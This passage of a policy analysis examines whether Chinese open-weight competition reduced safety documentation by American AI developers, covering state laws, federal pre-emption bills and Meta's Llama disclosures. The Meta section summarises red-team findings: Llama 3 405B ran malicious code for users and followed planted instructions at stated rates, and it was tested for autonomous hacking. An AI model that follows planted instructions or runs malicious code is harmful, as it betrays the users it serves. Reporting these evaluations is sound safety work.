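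The law doesn't exempt open weights. It requires disclosure before a developer makes a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a weight release well. A model card can meet this requirement.

SB 53 also leaves companies little room to dismiss a danger because Chinese models already pose it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore leave out a danger because the same instructions are in a textbook, but not because DeepSeek's model gives the same answer.

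New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model bill in 2026.

These laws matter less for open models than their wording suggests, mainly because of the computing threshold. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the 2.1 million hours OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b come to at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirteenth of California's threshold. gpt-oss-120b, the best-documented American open model, would probably not have needed a transparency report even if OpenAI had released it after the law took effect.

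The same is probably true of other American open models. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. To reach 10^26 operations, Google would have needed about 540 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. NVIDIA would have needed about 300 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses around 55 billion parameters at a time. Developers that publish token counts usually report tens of trillions. The law also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, but that would have to be enormous to bring the total to 10^26.

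These laws have therefore left safety documentation voluntary for most American open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, and Google's very general statements about Gemma 4 probably broke no rule. Larger releases could be treated differently. If Meta publishes the weights of a version of Muse Spark whose training exceeded the threshold, it would have to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments at the same time.

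AB 2013, a less well-known California law also in force since January 2026, covers smaller models because it has no computing threshold. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whether free or paid, to post a summary of their training data. The summary doesn't have to include any safety tests.

### Do the state laws reach Chinese developers?

On paper, the state laws can apply to Chinese developers. California's SB 53 defines a developer by computing power and sets a $500 million revenue threshold, regardless of nationality. New York's legislature wrote its law to cover models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model downloaded and run on a server in Manhattan.

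The computing threshold excludes many Chinese models too. Kimi K3 is one of the more likely exceptions because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but whether it crosses the threshold depends on how many of them it uses at a time and how much Moonshot trained it. Alibaba easily meets the revenue test, so any Qwen model above the computing threshold would subject the company to the full set of duties.

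Enforcement is harder. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a court first needs authority over the company, and the state needs a way to collect. Alibaba's cloud business has data centres in the United States, which could help California with both. DeepSeek mostly just lets Americans download its files or use its service over the internet. American companies that host a Chinese model aren't its developer, so these duties don't automatically pass to them.

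This difference in enforcement is a fair complaint, because a law that binds Google in practice and DeepSeek only in theory puts more of the burden on Google. Lawmakers could try to fix this by requiring hosting companies or government buyers to demand documentation for Chinese models. Exempting American developers would also even things out, but it would leave users without documentation from either country's developers.

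### Federal pre-emption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but in December 2025 Trump signed one that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt, or override, conflicting state rules.

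Members of Congress tried again in 2026 to pre-empt state AI laws, this time adding federal disclosure duties. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would block state laws on model development for three years and move the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to the federal level. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could override all three state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the draft's frontier-model requirements as the most important part for many developers. Roll Call quoted a safety group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

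Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues followed it on 23 July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The audit requirement would go beyond SB 53. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI, so he, at least, saw no conflict between competing and disclosing.

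The opening lines of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describe the bill as covering AI in "interstate and foreign commerce". That leaves open whether its duties would reach a Chinese lab that only posts weights online. A federal regulator would also have California's enforcement problem, though it could use sanctions and import rules that a state doesn't control.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger proposal in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block releases would affect open-weight developers most, since the government would have to use it before the weights were public.

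Pre-emption would reduce what American developers have to publish if Congress blocked the state laws and the federal duties came later, had a higher threshold, or never arrived. Developers would have to publish more if a bill like the FRONTIER Act passed with its audits intact. In their published reasons for these proposals, the sponsors don't mention thin Chinese documentation. They talk about avoiding a patchwork of state rules and keeping America's lead.

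LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that the Republicans no longer control. Until a federal law overrides them, California's rules stay in force and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

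## Did competition pull American documentation down?

If Chinese competition lowered American standards without anyone saying so, the evidence must be in what companies published. We would expect a developer to publish less about a later model than about an earlier one of similar or lower ability. The drop would come after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, and no other explanation would fit better. Meta's Llama models meet every condition except the last, and Google's Gemma models match the pattern less closely. IBM and OpenAI published more about their later models.

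### Meta before DeepSeek-R1

Meta had the most to lose to Chinese open models. *The best Chinese open-weight models* (Williams, 2025), a guide for the newsletter Understanding AI, describes Meta's Llama as the most prominent open-weight family before R1 and Alibaba's Qwen as the leading one by December 2025.

Meta published its main paper on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), six months before R1. About eleven pages cover safety. Meta wrote more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or capability and measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. The paper includes unflattering results for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, which ran malicious code for a user 10.4% of the time and followed instructions planted in text 21.7% of the time.

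Meta also ran three larger tests of dangerous capabilities:

- **Hacking by the model alone.** The model controlled one computer and tried to attack another with known flaws, following the stages of a ransomware attack. In 43 runs with two sizes of Llama 3, it mapped the network well but never broke in.
- **Help for human hackers.** Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in hacking. Each attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the 405-billion-parameter model as well. The model made no significant difference. Practice on the first challenge probably helped people with the second, so the design was, if anything, tilted towards finding a benefit.
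- **Help with chemical and biological weapons.** Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists graded the plans and found no significant difference.

Meta published neither the number of teams in its weapons study nor their scores, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the study could have missed. Still, few developers have published a human study of this kind for an open model. Meta followed the weapons study with a separate paper on hacking, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), and released the code for its tests of autonomous attacks so that others could repeat them.

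### Meta after DeepSeek-R1

Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, less than three months after R1, and Meta published no paper about it. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers release with their models, found none. Independent writers compiled *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) from Meta's announcement and model cards, though its title resembles that of Meta's 2024 paper.

Meta's safety documentation for Llama 4 is mostly the model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* largely reproduces. The card has 18 rows of capability results and estimates training emissions at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, but it has no figures on weapons or hacking.

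| Test | Llama 3 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Rates, compared with three unnamed competitors | Method described, no rates |
| Planted instructions | 21.7% succeeded | No figure |
| Hacking by the model alone | 43 runs, no successful break-in | Method and conclusion, no figures |
| Help for human hackers | Study with 62 volunteers | No study reported |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Study with human teams, result stated | Method described, no result |
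| Code for repeating the risk tests | Published for hacking | None |

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores Llama 4's documentation item by item, gave Meta no credit for publishing risk results, naming outside evaluators or showing how well its safety training worked. Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Llama 4 against it. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

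Llama 4 came with far less evidence about its dangers than Llama 3.1, although by Meta's own measurements it was more capable and so didn't need less testing. It disappointed many people who had expected more, but Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two versions it released, scored 69.8% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 49.0%. On a set of programming problems, Maverick scored 43.4% and the older model 27.7%.

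Meta's next open release, Muse Glimmer, complicates this explanation. It arrived in August 2026, when Chinese competition was stronger than at Llama 4's launch. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model 35 points on a general capability index, compared with 38 for a slightly smaller Qwen model. If competition steadily reduced documentation, Muse Glimmer's card should have contained even less than Llama 4's.

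Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* contains somewhat more than Llama 4's card in at least one respect. It has a section on chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, in which Meta rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Llama 4's card gave no conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Muse Glimmer for open release under its current safety framework. Meta still published much more about Llama 3, and readers can't check the Muse Glimmer rating.

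### Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI

Google is the other American developer whose documentation shrank. It published hacking scores for Gemma 2 in 2024, only a one-word verdict on weapons for Gemma 3, and no dangerous-capability results for the much stronger Gemma 4.

The first decline in documentation, with Gemma 3, came about two months after R1. That timing fits Chinese competition, but it also fits other explanations. Google had probably done much of the work on Gemma 3 before R1 came out in January 2025. It was also publishing more about its hosted Gemini models, and may have reasoned that tests on a stronger Gemini covered a weaker Gemma. That reasoning would be sounder if Google had published it, and it doesn't account for the risk that someone retrains the downloadable model.

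NVIDIA's record doesn't show whether its safety documentation declined, because a comparison would need dangerous-capability results for both the 2024 Nemotron-4 and Nemotron 3, and at least one of them lacks these results. Among the 13 developers in Williams's guide, however, only NVIDIA and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI release training data and code as well as weights.

OpenAI's last open-weight language model before gpt-oss was GPT-2, in 2019, so it has no recent open model to compare with gpt-oss. But gpt-oss came out seven months after R1, when Chinese models were beginning to lead the market, and OpenAI tested it more thoroughly than any rival had tested an open model. Competition therefore didn't force every American developer to publish thin documentation.

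### Did companies with less Chinese competition change too?

If Chinese open models caused the decline, American companies selling hosted models should have changed less than American companies releasing weights. The best available check is the yearly index in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies' transparency out of 100.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Model scored in 2025 |
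|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Open weights |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Hosted |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Hosted |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Hosted |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Hosted |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Hosted |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Open weights |
| Mistral (France) | 55 | 18 | −37 | Hosted |

Of the two American companies scored on open models, one company's score rose and the other's fell, each by about 31 points, for an average rise of one point. The scores of the five American companies scored on hosted models fell by about two points on average. This comparison doesn't show an effect of Chinese competition, but with only two companies in one group, it can't rule one out. The score of the French company Mistral, whose main model was hosted, fell furthest.

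Part of every fall in score may come from a harder test, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged from 2024, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. A harder test can't explain why IBM gained 31 points while Meta lost 29 on the same questions. The index also covers much more than safety, including training data, computing power and privacy. Meta lost points on questions about how it built the model, the model itself and how people use it, so it became less open in general, not just about safety.

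Meta's answers came to resemble those of a Chinese company. In 2025 it had the same result as Alibaba on 75 of the 100 questions, compared with 65 to 68 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But Meta also matched xAI on 75. Companies with low scores tend to match because they fail to disclose many of the same things, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Meta copied Alibaba.

### What else could explain the decline?

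One explanation, that the models were too weak to need testing, works reasonably well for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 4 Maverick or Gemma 4. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute classed Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss as non-frontier models, meaning that they weren't among their companies' most advanced. But it classed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a frontier model, and Gemma 4 was far more capable than Gemma 3.

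Meta's card leaves out a better version of this argument. Llama 4 may have added less danger to the world than Llama 3 had, because anyone could already download R1 by April 2025. If Meta ran fewer tests for that reason, Chinese capability would have reduced American testing by lowering the marginal risk of a new model.

Speed is a more plausible explanation, at least for the missing human studies, because a study with dozens of volunteers and expert graders takes months to arrange. Money is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Meta used 7.38 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips to train the two Llama 4 models, which would cost about $15 million at $2 an hour. Google's remark about balancing development speed with safety testing is the most direct statement about speed, but Google didn't say whose models it was hurrying to match.

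However, speed better explains why a company would run fewer tests than why it would withhold results. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for weapons and hacking, and adding the scores to the card would have taken very little time. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company might withhold such results because published risks could expose it to lawsuits from customers or people its model has harmed, whereas capability scores help to sell the model. This reason has nothing to do with China, but it also applied to Meta in 2024, so it can't explain the change on its own.

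Competition among American companies may also have pulled documentation down. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, how little a large American company feels able to publish depends mainly on how much its American peers publish. Meta could then cut its disclosures by half and still rank in the same group as Google and OpenAI.

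A retreat from open weights may also explain part of the record. Meta concentrated on hosted models in the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. According to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, Meta published a safety and preparedness report for Muse Spark, covering chemical, biological and cyber threats. Initial assessments found high chemical and biological risk, which Meta said it had addressed with several layers of safeguards. Google likewise publishes more about Gemini than about Gemma, so at both companies the hosted flagship gets the fuller report. But a retreat from open weights can't explain the documentation of Llama 4, which was Meta's flagship and had open weights.

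The reasons companies gave for not reporting offer little support for blaming China. Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted prepared a report for the 2025 index, half as many as the year before. Of those that declined, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business selling to other businesses, and another that its team was too busy. Companies seldom volunteer an embarrassing motive, so their silence about China is weak evidence that it played no part. Still, it leaves the case for a downward pull resting almost entirely on timing.

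Timing is a poor guide to whether competition pulled American documentation down, because more than one thing changed in January 2025. That month, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which Özcan and colleagues note had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. By the time Llama 4 and Gemma 3 came out, a company that wanted to publish less had both a friendlier government and a new Chinese rival.

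### Pressure to publish more

Laws that push developers to document more mostly arrived too late to affect Llama 4. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, and California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. Muse Glimmer's card appeared eight days after the European penalties began, but that may be a coincidence. European law requires developers to publish little beyond a summary of their training data, and the EU's code of practice only encourages them to publish more. Meta had not signed the code by December 2025, and its Llama 4 licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

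European rules have influenced some American documents. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the European code, to its Frontier Safety Framework. That framework mainly shapes Google's reports on its hosted models, so Gemma's users have seen little benefit.

Meta also created pressure for itself. SiliconANGLE reported that the company's board was adopting a structure for setting safety criteria for releases. Mark Zuckerberg announced the structure in an August 2026 essay, in which he also asked the US government to remove regulatory obstacles to open models. Better internal checks wouldn't necessarily lead to better public documents.

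Business customers seem to matter more. The three highest-scoring companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. IBM advertises its Granite models as trustworthy, and it was the only one of the 13 companies to publish risk tests that outsiders could fully repeat. But selling to businesses isn't enough to make a company transparent, since Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored 39.

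### Did thin Chinese documentation make safety a selling point?

American developers could have responded to DeepSeek and Alibaba by publishing more safety documentation, to give buyers a reason to choose an American model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best evidence that this happened, since OpenAI promoted its review process as a step towards new standards and compared the model with three Chinese ones. OpenAI could also appeal to customers who had doubts about Chinese models. Williams spoke to several people whose organisations couldn't use them because of branding or compliance. He also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that people greatly underestimate how many companies are in this position.

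However, customers who reject a model because it is Chinese will accept an American one whether or not it has a good model card. Lambert says their main worry is that a Chinese developer may have tampered with the model's outputs, and nobody can rule that out without the training data. A refusal rate or a biology score wouldn't reassure them. Google could therefore sell Gemma 4 to these customers on its origin alone.

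Other customers accept thin documentation. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough. Qwen became the most downloaded model family in the world, which would be unlikely if buyers rewarded good documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* likewise concludes that demand doesn't drive governance documentation.

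The motives at OpenAI and IBM are also uncertain. OpenAI's researchers justified their caution by noting how little a developer can do after releasing weights, which would be true even if no Chinese lab existed. IBM's advertising contrasts Granite with models trained on pirated data or producing biased answers, which are complaints about American developers at least as much as Chinese ones. IBM's documentation was also ahead of Meta's in 2024, before R1. Chinese competition may have made OpenAI's and IBM's documentation more useful for selling, but there is little evidence that it was why they published it.

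Competition's influence is clearer in licensing than in safety testing. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses, but Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't. Qwen models, most of which also use Apache 2.0, made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, so Meta had a commercial reason to match their terms. But OpenAI had released gpt-oss under the same licence a year before Muse Glimmer, so Meta may have been following an American competitor.

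### What a handful of developers can show

Only three American open-weight developers have a before-and-after record that points clearly in one direction. Meta and Google published less, and IBM published more, though IBM's record comes from a general transparency score. If each company were equally likely to publish more or less regardless of China, all three would have published less one time in eight. Even three declines would therefore have been weak evidence that Chinese competition reduced documentation, and there were only two.

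IBM and OpenAI faced Chinese competition and still published a great deal, so competition didn't make thin documentation unavoidable. Meta, however, published much less about a more capable model, so American practice didn't hold steady.

Published documents can't show why Meta documented Llama 4 less fully than Llama 3. Llama 3 may also be a misleading starting point. Meta led the first transparency index in 2023 and came close to IBM in 2024, so it had been unusually open and had more room to decline. Meta's internal discussions about Llama 4's model card, or a detailed account from the staff who decided not to write a paper, would be much better evidence than another comparison of published documents.

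Meta may soon provide a cleaner test, because it plans to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Readers could then compare that version's documentation with the safety report on the hosted one. Any difference would show how Meta treats open releases, but not whether Chinese competition was the cause.
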